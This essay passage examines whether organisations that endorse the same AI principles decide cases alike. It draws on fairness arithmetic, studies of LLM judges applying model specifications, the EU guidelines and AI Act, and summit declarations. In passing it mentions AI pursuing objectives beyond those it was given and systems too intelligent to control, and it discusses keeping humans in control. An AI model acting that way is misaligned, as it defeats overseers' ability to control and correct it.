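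A court can also settle a disagreement, but only for those who have to obey it. Germany's Supreme Court could overrule a German judge who allowed too little time, but nobody could overrule the Austrian Supreme Court. Even a supreme court's ruling may be open to dispute. Schwenzer reads a 2004 German decision about paprika powder as rejecting a two-week limit, while Andersen thinks it may show the court backing away from the one-month period.

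AI principles have only weaker substitutes for courts. These include companies' own staff, the OECD committee that reviews governments' progress, and auditors, researchers and journalists, who can publicise failures. Meta's Oversight Board, which has published reasoned rulings on the company's content decisions since 2021, is more like a court, but it interprets only one company's rules, so its rulings cannot show whether two companies mean the same thing by "fairness". Courts do hear disputes about AI, but they apply statutes and contracts, not merged lists of principles.

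## Do those who share a principle decide cases alike?

Lawyers could see that German and French judges read "a reasonable time" differently because judges in both countries had ruled on real deliveries. Organisations that endorse the same AI principle rarely have to decide the same case, so their differences are harder to see. But some arithmetic is enough to show that two organisations that endorse fairness could demand incompatible systems.

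### Two ways to be fair to borrowers

Suppose a bank uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, and rejects everyone the software flags. The bank has 100 younger applicants, 50 of whom would default, and 100 older applicants, 20 of whom would. The software flags 80 per cent of the future defaulters in each group.

There are at least two reasonable ways to check whether this is fair. *Equal precision* means the same share of flagged applicants in each group would have defaulted, so a flag is equally reliable for both groups. *Equal false positive rates* means the software wrongly flags the same share of good borrowers in each group.

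| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Good borrowers flagged by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40 of 50 flags (80%) | 16 of 20 flags (80%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 good borrowers (20%) | 4 of 80 good borrowers (5%) |

The software is equally precise for both groups, since four out of five flags are right in each. But it turns away 20 per cent of the younger people who would have repaid, and only 5 per cent of the older ones.

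Better programming would not remove this gap unless it changed one of the other numbers. If *p* is the share of a group who would default, *v* is the precision and *s* is the share of defaulters the software catches, then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*

The software correctly flags *s* × *p* of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − *v*) / *v* mistaken ones, or one for every four correct flags in this case. Dividing the mistaken flags by the good borrowers, who make up 1 − *p* of the group, gives the false positive rate. So if *v* and *s* are the same for both groups, the group with more defaulters has the higher false positive rate.

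Alexandra Chouldechova derived this formula in a 2017 paper. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result at about the same time for software that gives each person a risk score. Roughly, the conflict disappears only if both groups have the same default rate or the software makes no mistakes. The bank could also equalise both measures by catching only 20 per cent of the younger defaulters, but it would then lend to the other 40 defaulters.

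A critic of the bank might instead ask for software that still catches 80 per cent of the defaulters but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good borrowers in each group, or 5 younger people and 8 older ones. The older applicants would then have a complaint, because a third of the older people flagged would have repaid (8 of 24), compared with a ninth of the younger people flagged (5 of 45).

The bank and its critic can both sincerely endorse fairness. Each already defines it exactly, so a more precise definition would not settle their argument.

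People had this argument about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, and both sides made claims that were largely true. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that its ratings were about equally accurate for both groups.

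Still, people who disagree about which system is fair may agree about nearly every applicant. If the mistakes made by the bank's software and its critic's software overlap as much as possible, the two programs give different answers for only 9 of the 200 applicants. The mathematics also shows only that people who endorse fairness *can* disagree, not how many do.

### How people define and weigh the same values

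For *Lost in Translation* (2026), Oguine, Oguine and colleagues interviewed 14 AI experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Jamaica, Bangladesh and New Zealand. They asked each expert to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context".

The experts often described privacy as belonging to families and communities as well as individuals. They connected transparency with trust and the ability to question a decision, more than with technical disclosure. One described farmers who became uncomfortable sharing their data because nobody could explain how an AI tool knew whether it would rain. The experts thought of fairness mainly as access and representation. By that standard, the bank could equalise every error rate and still be unfair if only people with smartphones could apply.

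Different definitions of a principle lead to different decisions in some cases but not others. Suppose a woman agrees to give a health company her DNA. Her consent is enough if privacy is hers alone, but if it also belongs to her family, the company may have to ask her relatives, who share much of that DNA. On either definition, the company must not take her sample in secret.

The study is weak evidence about how often such differences matter, mainly because Oguine and colleagues asked participants for definitions rather than decisions on cases. A person asked to define privacy "based on your cultural context" will probably look for something distinctive to say. The researchers approached 62 people and completed 14 interviews, and they say their findings do not represent whole cultures. They also attribute their main quotation about Māori ideas of privacy to a participant listed under Bangladesh,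 so it is unclear whose view it was.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* describes a larger experiment that measured how much 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia care about each principle. Each participant imagined getting medical treatment, applying for a loan or taking a course, then chose 11 times between two AI systems. Each system had four of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had identified, summarized in short phrases such as "designed to be fair in operation".

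Overall, participants gave the most weight to privacy, followed by fairness and transparency, and the least to sustainability and solidarity. But even the largest difference was modest. Under the researchers' model, about 56 per cent of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity. The largest group, 47 per cent of participants, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility.

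Priorities also varied with the country and the use. Chinese participants gave privacy only about a third of its overall weight, while Australians gave it more than one and a half times its overall weight. Fairness mattered most for loans, and avoiding harm became more important in medicine. The method may explain some of the difference between countries, since the researchers recruited Chinese participants through a different website. These participants gave less weight to most principles, which could mean they cared less or chose less consistently.

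People who all endorse privacy and fairness may still weigh them differently against each other. The experiment could not show whether participants understood the principles in the same way. Two people who both chose the "fair" loan system might have pictured different software, one imagining what the bank would call fair and the other what its critic would.

Roberts and Zarrin (2025) came closer to testing decisions in *From Values to Frameworks*. They interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Each person reasoned through three scenarios that became more serious in stages. In one, an agent assigns jobs to field workers, and managers start using its recommendations to decide bonuses and promotions. The agent turns out to favour people willing to work irregular hours, who are more often young, male and childless.

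Roberts and Zarrin expected the participants to weigh twelve common values, such as fairness, privacy and dignity, but most rarely did. Some reasoned mainly about what was legal and what the customer wanted, some about technical safeguards and human review, and others about moral responsibility beyond the law. A software engineer compared an AI agent to a note-taking program and asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" A product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong".

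This suggests that a list of values may have little to do with how AI developers approach a problem. However, Roberts and Zarrin did not report how often the participants recommended the same action. The engineer and the product manager might both change the scheduling agent, the engineer because the customer could lose a lawsuit and the product manager because the agent was unfair to parents. Sorting the participants into styles was also subjective. The paper quotes one engineering manager as an example of reasoning about safeguards, and later describes the same person as consistently focused on customers.

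### Giving AI models the same rules

Researchers have much more control when AI models make the decisions. They can give several models the same text, test each one on thousands of cases, and repeat the questions to see whether the answers change. Developers also rely on such judgments, often using one model to check another's answers against written rules during training.

The results are only an indirect guide to what people and organisations would do. Models learn from much of the same text, which could make them agree more than people would, but they also make mistakes that a careful person would not.

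In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's model specification, which sets out how the company's AI should behave. They used AI to write more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile values. In one, a user asked for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs. Three models from different companies (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the whole specification and judged whether 5,000 answers to such requests complied with it.

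Each pair of these judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of the answers. Claude found a problem with 48 per cent of the answers, and the other two with about 36 per cent each. Judges who flagged answers at random at those rates would have agreed about half the time, so the models agreed much more often than chance would predict but were far from unanimous. Newer models might agree more.

In one disputed case, a parent wanted a science curriculum that would prepare children for college without mentioning evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. Of the two models judging the answer, o3 accepted it because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. Both accepted that answers should be accurate, but they disagreed about whether an omission could make an answer inaccurate.

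The choice of cases strongly affected the results. Zhang and colleagues also checked answers from five models that OpenAI had trained to follow the specification. A majority of the judges passed all five answers in 76 per cent of a random sample of the scenarios, but in only 18 per cent of the scenarios chosen because the models responded very differently. Even the random sample consisted of requests designed to create a dilemma, so everyday requests would probably produce more agreement.

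Answers can comply with the same rule and still differ. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused and were judged compliant, but some suggested legal ways to stay safe while others offered no help.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five models judged whether chatbots' replies in ordinary conversations with people complied with each of 56 rules. The researchers adapted the rules from the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. One of the most divisive rules, which required replies to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, split the models in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

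This way of counting makes disagreement look common, because one dissenter is enough for a case to count as a disagreement. If each of five judges had an independent 10 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer, at least one would disagree with the others in 41 per cent of cases. Yet any two of them would agree 82 per cent of the time.

Much of the disagreement may also have come from poor drafting. For example, a judge applying a rule about equality has to decide whether a reply that fixes a spreadsheet formula breaks the rule by not mentioning equality. He et al. used AI to reword five rules that had produced different verdicts depending on how a model interpreted them. One rule had said that replies "must discourage and oppose" torture, and the new version said that they "must not promote or condone" it. After the rewording, a model that read each rule in twelve different ways, such as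 narrowly or broadly, reached nearly the same verdict every time.

Most of the seven people who compared the selected versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the new rule on torture requires less than the original. A history lesson that describes the rack without condemning it might break the original rule but would comply with the new one. Judges could therefore have agreed about torture and disagreed only about whether a reply has to condemn it. If so, the wording divided judges who had the same values, whereas critics of AI principles usually worry that shared wording hides different values.

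Judges can also disagree because they are inconsistent. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gave six models the same principles and pairs of answers, and asked which answer each principle favoured. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed 72 per cent of the time. But when the same model judged a pair twice, it gave the same verdict only about 80 per cent of the time.

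Different models disagreed in 28 per cent of cases, but they would have disagreed in about 20 per cent even if they had all understood the principles identically. Differences between the models account for only about eight percentage points. Clifford and colleagues stress those differences, but most of the disagreement also appeared with a single model.

It also matters whether the principles settle the case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of case. In *consensus*, at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it. In *conflict*, principles favour different answers. In *indifference*, no principle favours either answer. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that a large share of the data used to train models involved conflict or indifference. The people or models judging the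 answers sometimes disagreed even in cases of consensus.

When shared principles conflict in a case, people who disagree about it may only have different priorities. But if the principles all support the same decision and people still disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake or understands a principle differently. Disagreement in the second kind of case is therefore better evidence that they agreed only on the wording of the principles.

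### The same rule alone and in a list

Merging puts each principle into a list with others, which may change how people apply it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six models for this effect with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's specification. Each model judged 500 scenarios, once with each rule by itself and once with the whole list.

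When the models saw the whole list of rules instead of a single rule, their verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount on 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the model, and were almost always more lenient. In one scenario, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violations when it saw all 57.

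If people react as the models did, an organisation may apply a principle less strictly when it adopts that principle as part of a long list. Leniency can be sensible. A judge whose only rule is "be creative" may criticise a plain answer about tax, while one who also has a rule about being concise may reasonably accept it. Leniency is more worrying when a rule is supposed to be absolute, such as one that forbids AI to pursue any objectives other than those it was given. Liao and colleagues found leniency on that rule in all six models.

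They also compared each model's verdict on a whole list with its separate verdicts on the rules in it. The verdicts were inconsistent in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of scenarios with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Part of this increase comes simply from checking more rules, since a judge with a 1 per cent chance of wrongly finding a violation in each check would find at least one in 44 per cent of scenarios after 57 separate checks. The comparison of individual rules does not have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence.

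Liao and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by having a model revise the list. The two best versions both stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. Merged lists of AI principles often leave this out.

### How much disagreement would matter

A disagreement rate means little unless one knows how the researchers chose the cases. Suppose two companies share a principle of transparency but decide 40 per cent of hard cases and 2 per cent of routine cases differently. If one case in twenty is hard, they disagree on about 4 per cent of all cases, but a researcher who tested only the hard ones would report 40 per cent.

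Routine cases can mislead by making a shared principle seem more influential than it is. Both companies would probably refuse to invent a false reason for turning down a loan, and so would most companies that had never endorsed transparency. To find out whether the shared principle makes a difference, a researcher would have to compare the two with companies that do not share it.

If the agreement is real, organisations that share a principle should rarely disagree on ordinary cases. They should disagree only slightly more often than one careful person contradicts herself when she sees the same case again a month later, and much less often than organisations that do not share the principle. Disagreement on perhaps one ordinary case in twenty would be consistent with real agreement, although that might be too much if the cases were cancer diagnoses. A high rate of disagreement on cases designed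 to divide people, like those of Zhang and colleagues, would be only weak evidence against it.

If the agreement is only in the wording, endorsing a principle should make almost no difference to how cases are decided. Two banks that both endorse transparency would disagree about as often as two banks of which only one endorses it. Both rates could be 10 per cent or 40 per cent, because the critics claim only that they are about the same. None of the experiments on AI models compared judges with and without a rule, so they cannot confirm the critics' view, even where the models disagreed a lot.

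Those who think shallow agreement is useful should expect disagreement to be rare in most kinds of case and common in a few, which people could recognise in advance and refer to somebody with the authority to decide. The results from He and colleagues look somewhat like this. Some rules divided the models far more than others, and rewording five of them removed much of the disagreement over those five. Members of the National Commission on research ethics did even better, agreeing on nearly every case while giving different reasons. Disagreements scattered unpredictably across ordinary cases would count against this view, because nobody would know when to ask for a ruling.

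The same test would not be difficult to run on people. Researchers could give 100 loan applications to staff at organisations that endorse the same list of principles and to staff at organisations that do not. They could include some applications twice to measure how consistently each person decides. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) already recommends that developers supplement the principles they give AI with human decisions on cases from many settings and cultures. If several people decided each case independently, those decisions would also show which principles people apply alike.

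## Does vague agreement become precise when principles turn into rules?

The European Union has tried Seger's route from vague principles to precise rules on a larger scale than anyone else. Its experts published voluntary guidelines in 2019, and in 2024 its legislators adopted the AI Act, a law with heavy fines.

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the 52 people who wrote the guidelines. They included academics, company employees, trade unionists and consumer advocates. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated their work, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission wanted the group to go beyond another list of principles and tell developers what to do in practice.

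At the most general level, the guidelines have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. These are close to Floridi and Cowls's five, without beneficence, which was one of the points the members argued about most. From the four principles the group derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
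- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

A list of questions then helps developers check their own systems against each requirement.

The guidelines' requirements are more definite than those in most merged lists. Transparency, for example, has three parts: keeping records of the data and processes behind a decision, explaining the decision, and telling people that they are dealing with AI. Klöver and Fanta point out in *No red lines* that, under the guidelines, people should also be able to demand an explanation when AI has a decisive influence on their lives. That would cover the woman whose loan application a bank's software turned down. But nobody had to follow the guidelines, so she could count on an explanation only if the bank had volunteered to give one.

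During a public consultation, people asked what to do when two requirements conflict. The group responded with a section on trade-offs. Developers should weigh the requirements and document their choice. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. The guidelines leave developers to judge which trade-offs are acceptable.

### The missing red lines

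Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, thought some uses of AI should never be open to a trade-off. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining these "red lines". They held workshops and drew up a list that included autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people by facial recognition, and AI that hides what it is. According to Metzinger, industry members then pushed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. The published guidelines call such uses "critical concerns".

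Industry held 26 of the group's 52 seats, 23 through companies and three through trade associations. Only four members were specialists in ethics. In slides from March, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and warned of "ethics-washing", which he defined as cultivating ethical debate in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, gave a similar account, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared.

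Bonefeld-Dahl did not comment on this to Klöver and Fanta, but told another reporter that the group's work had been balanced and not tilted towards industry. Smuha replied in more detail that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the others, and that on some of the most controversial points members did not divide according to the interests they represented. Every member, including Metzinger, signed the guidelines, and nobody used the right to publish a dissenting opinion.

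What happened to another passage supports Smuha. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become too intelligent to control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if those concerns stayed in. The section shrank to a footnote. The strongest objections Klöver and Fanta describe in that case did not come from companies.

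But the consensus rule is a weaker defence than Smuha suggests. Although it stops a group from adding something to the text against the others' wishes, it also lets a determined minority block any proposal, including a ban, by refusing to agree.

Metzinger and Pachl were both on the losing side, so their accounts may be biased. But the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI* reports that a Microsoft official publicly praised the group's first draft for casting these uses as "concerns" rather than "red lines". This shows that a large company saw a difference between the two terms and preferred the softer one, though it doesn't prove that industry caused the change.

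Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world. In an opinion article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them a compromise "of which I am not proud" and said the United States and China had nothing comparable. Campaigners kept asking for firm limits. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability*, for example, urged the Commission to set Europe's red lines.

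The AI Act later banned some of what Metzinger had wanted to rule out.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Not covered, because the Act exempts military systems |
| Scoring citizens | Banned if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated context |
| Identifying people by facial recognition | Police may not do it live in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people |
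| AI that hides what it is | People must be told that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including reading employees' emotions at work and, since December 2026, making sexual images of people without their consent. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

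Firm prohibitions that could not stay in a consensus document became law once the decision passed to legislators, who can outvote their opponents. Someone who read the 2019 guidelines as a list of what Europeans agreed to forbid would have expected a much weaker law.

### What oversight and transparency became

The AI Act applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants, sort job applications or mark exams. The 2019 guidelines addressed every kind of AI, but the Act imposes almost no obligations for a film recommender.

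Human oversight became a duty for two parties. The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although for smaller businesses the maximum is the lower of the two.

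The EU's AI Act divides transparency into several duties owed to different people. If a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, the supplier must give the bank instructions that let it interpret the system's output. Article 50 requires notices to the public about chatbots and synthetic content. Article 86 lets an applicant who is refused a loan ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role in the refusal and the main elements of the decision. *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* (Burri, 2022) pointed out that the Commission's 2021 proposal lacked this right.

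The Act therefore entitles an applicant in the EU to reasons as well as a notice, which the word "transparency" alone did not settle. The right to reasons is weaker than the duty of oversight, though, because breaching article 86 does not carry the 3 per cent fine. Each member state decides how to penalise a bank that refuses to explain.

Other requirements lost most of their force. The Act includes some rules on documenting the energy use of general-purpose models, but otherwise leaves environmental well-being mainly to voluntary codes of conduct. It does the same with the guidelines' advice to involve affected people in design and to build diverse teams. The Act's preamble mentions all seven requirements from 2019, but describes the guidelines as non-binding.

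Burri also noticed that the proposal often replaced decisions about substance with procedures. Suppliers had to reduce a system's risks until they were "judged acceptable", and the suppliers largely made that judgment themselves. The rules on human oversight had the same weakness because they did not require people to have real control over each result. The final Act requires "effective" oversight, but a bank could still argue that a reviewer with thirty seconds per application provides it.

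### Google, Microsoft and the prospect of a law

Critics of AI principles expect hidden disagreements to emerge when someone turns the principles into rules. Evers looked for this in the years before the AI Act in *Talking Past Each Other*, a study presented at the 2024 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

Evers compared what the European Commission, Google and Microsoft published about AI ethics between 2017 and June 2023. The sources on voluntary ethics included the 2019 guidelines and the companies' principles, blogs and videos. For binding rules, Evers used the Commission's 2021 proposal and the companies' responses to public consultations. Evers applied critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how authors name things, how they argue and whose interests they speak for. The analysis distinguished "lexical congruence", roughly agreement in wording, from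 "semantic congruence", roughly agreement in substance.

While the rules were voluntary, the three used similar headings and seemed to mean fairly similar things by them. All three treated fairness mainly as correcting technical bias. The Commission was much more specific about transparency than the companies, whose statements were too abstract for anyone to tell whether they agreed with the Commission.

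The 2021 proposal made them more specific. It gave regulators full access to the data used to train high-risk systems, and to the source code where they needed it. Google and Microsoft objected, citing security, privacy and trade secrets. Google argued, for instance, that handing over datasets could expose personal information that a company would otherwise have deleted.

The proposal also required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Google said this was not technically feasible, and Microsoft said it would be unworkable in some cases and inadequate in others. Microsoft preferred to test results, for example by checking that a system provides a similar quality of service to different demographic groups.

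These two approaches to fairness would sometimes lead to opposite decisions. A lender with flawed data would break the Commission's rule on data but pass Microsoft's test if its software were equally reliable for younger and older applicants. Another lender could satisfy the rule with excellent data and still fail Microsoft's test because its software makes far more mistakes about older applicants.

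Evers concluded that the prospect of a binding law exposed conflicts that the earlier language had concealed. The evidence fits this conclusion, but it comes from one researcher's reading of passages from three organisations. Evers acknowledges that the choice of passages may have been biased and that the study cannot prove the proposal caused the change.

Some of the conflict may also have been new. Google had promised people relevant explanations but had never promised regulators its source code, so its objection did not contradict its principles. The Commission's view also changed between its 2019 guidelines, which traced unfairness to human prejudice and market practices as well as data, and its proposal, which concentrated on data. Error-free datasets are so hard to achieve that even someone who cared deeply about fairness could have objected to requiring them.

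The final Act moved closer to the companies' position on both points. Data must now be free of errors "to the best extent possible", and regulators can demand source code only after other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. Evers's study ends before these changes. The changes suggest that some of the conflict was about drafting and could be settled by negotiation, although the source code dispute was also about how much power regulators should have over companies.

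### Who writes the details

Words like "effective" and "appropriate" remain throughout the Act, and technical standards are supposed to define them in practice. If a supplier follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that its system meets the corresponding requirement. Suppliers can comply in other ways, but most will probably prefer the standard because otherwise they have to show that their own method is good enough.

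Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for these standards. Experts nominated through national standards bodies do most of the drafting. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the bodies working on AI are heavily skewed towards the technology industry.

Some of this has an innocent explanation, since people who know how to test whether a system resists hacking often work for companies that build such systems. Their expertise is less relevant to deciding how long a bank's reviewer should spend on each application. That depends on how much inconvenience to the bank is worth accepting to protect applicants, which engineers have no special authority to decide. If a standards committee decides anyway, it will be making a choice that legislators avoided, with less public attention.

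The harmonised standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, published in October 2026, covers quality management, or how a supplier organises its work. The rest are still in development.

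The missing standards were one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow in August 2028. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay, although they still had to start telling customers in August 2026 when they were talking to a chatbot.

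Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that delaying them does not solve this problem. People who want stricter rules have a different reason to complain, because more than seven years after the guidelines called for human oversight, no regulator can yet fine a bank under the Act for a reviewer who approves every rejection without reading it.

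### How much the shared words contributed

Burri gives the best case for treating the ethical principles as a useful starting point. Burri found that the duties on data, transparency and security in the Commission's 2021 proposal reflected earlier documents. For example, the IEEE and the Montreal Declaration had both dealt with bias or discrimination before the Commission proposed rules on biased data. Burri calls this "norm diffusion", the gradual passage of informal norms into national and EU law.

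The expert group also helped bring about binding rules. In June 2019, three months after finishing the guidelines, it published policy recommendations in which it asked the EU to consider mandatory record-keeping, auditing and advance checks for AI with a significant effect on people's lives. Because half of the group's members represented industry, these recommendations count against the suspicion that the guidelines served only to prevent regulation. The group also made the kind of progress Seger had in mind, moving from agreement on general principles to more specific requests.

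But a resemblance between principles and law doesn't show that one caused the other. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, before most AI principle documents existed. When a computer alone made an important decision about someone, the regulation already gave that person some right to human intervention and to information about the logic involved. The AI Act's system of standards and conformity checks comes from European product safety law, which is even older. Burri found that the Act's procedural duties were hard to trace to ethical principles. Legislators might have required oversight and transparency without any of the merged lists.

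The decisions that matter most to the loan applicant all came after 2019. Legislators classified credit scoring as high-risk, added a right to an explanation and set the fines. They then postponed the rules. A standards committee may decide how careful the human reviewer has to be. People who agreed on the seven requirements could have disagreed about each of these decisions.

The shared words therefore seem to have influenced which subjects the law covered more than what it required. This is how an incompletely theorized agreement is supposed to work, as long as the people who fill in the details are accountable to those affected. Applicants could at least vote for members of the European Parliament, but they have much less influence over a standards committee.

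### Agreements between governments

Governments have also tried to agree on AI with one another, and the results vary in how much they demand.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. A country that ratifies the treaty must ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also provide for transparency, oversight and remedies.

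The treaty is less strict about other private companies. Each party must address the risks these companies create, but it can either apply the treaty's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The EU can rely on the AI Act to regulate the applicant's bank. Another country could argue that its existing consumer law is appropriate enough, and an applicant there might gain nothing.

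This choice weakens the treaty, but it makes the disagreement visible. Anyone can read the declarations and see which governments have accepted the obligations for private companies. A sentence such as "parties shall promote responsible AI in the private sector" would have hidden that difference. The American Law Institute's rule about identifying minority positions also makes disagreement visible.

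The statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 had no such mechanism. Its signatories, about 60 countries including China and India, supported AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, trustworthy and sustainable for people and the planet. The statement was not binding, so they did not have to pass laws, change how their agencies used AI or report on their progress.

Britain and the United States declined to sign. The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, which suggests that the American government disliked the statement's policy direction. These refusals are more informative than many of the signatures because they show that even a nonbinding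 text can imply a policy that some governments reject.

A year later, the summit in New Delhi produced a declaration endorsed by nearly 90 countries and international organisations, this time including Britain, China and the United States. The text covers seven themes, among them wider access to AI, economic growth, trustworthy systems, skills and energy efficiency. Its main initiatives are voluntary, so a government could endorse it without changing what it does.

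Both the Paris statement and the New Delhi text required little of their signatories, so that doesn't explain why the American and British governments endorsed only the second. Its emphasis on access and growth may have suited the American government better, and diplomatic relations with the host may also have played a part. The additional endorsements don't show that these governments had come to agree on how to regulate AI.

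The newest proposal is British. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
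- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

There is no international agreement to sign yet, so nobody has to change what they do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI laws. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, which may make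 agreement difficult.

Governments could nearly all endorse human control of AI and still disagree about what it requires. Suppose a company lets AI agents design and run the experiments that will improve its next model, while one employee reads a daily summary and can switch everything off. One government might say the off switch keeps a human in control, a rule that would hardly affect the company. Another might require someone to approve each experiment before it starts, which would slow the company down considerably.

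The announcement of the compact also describes a British cyber security bill, under which providers of essential services such as energy and water must report serious attacks within 24 hours and face tougher fines if they cut corners. The compact's standard for AI developers is only to be "quick to report incidents". A company that took three weeks could claim to have been quick, and until governments agree on a deadline, none would have clear grounds to say it had broken the compact.
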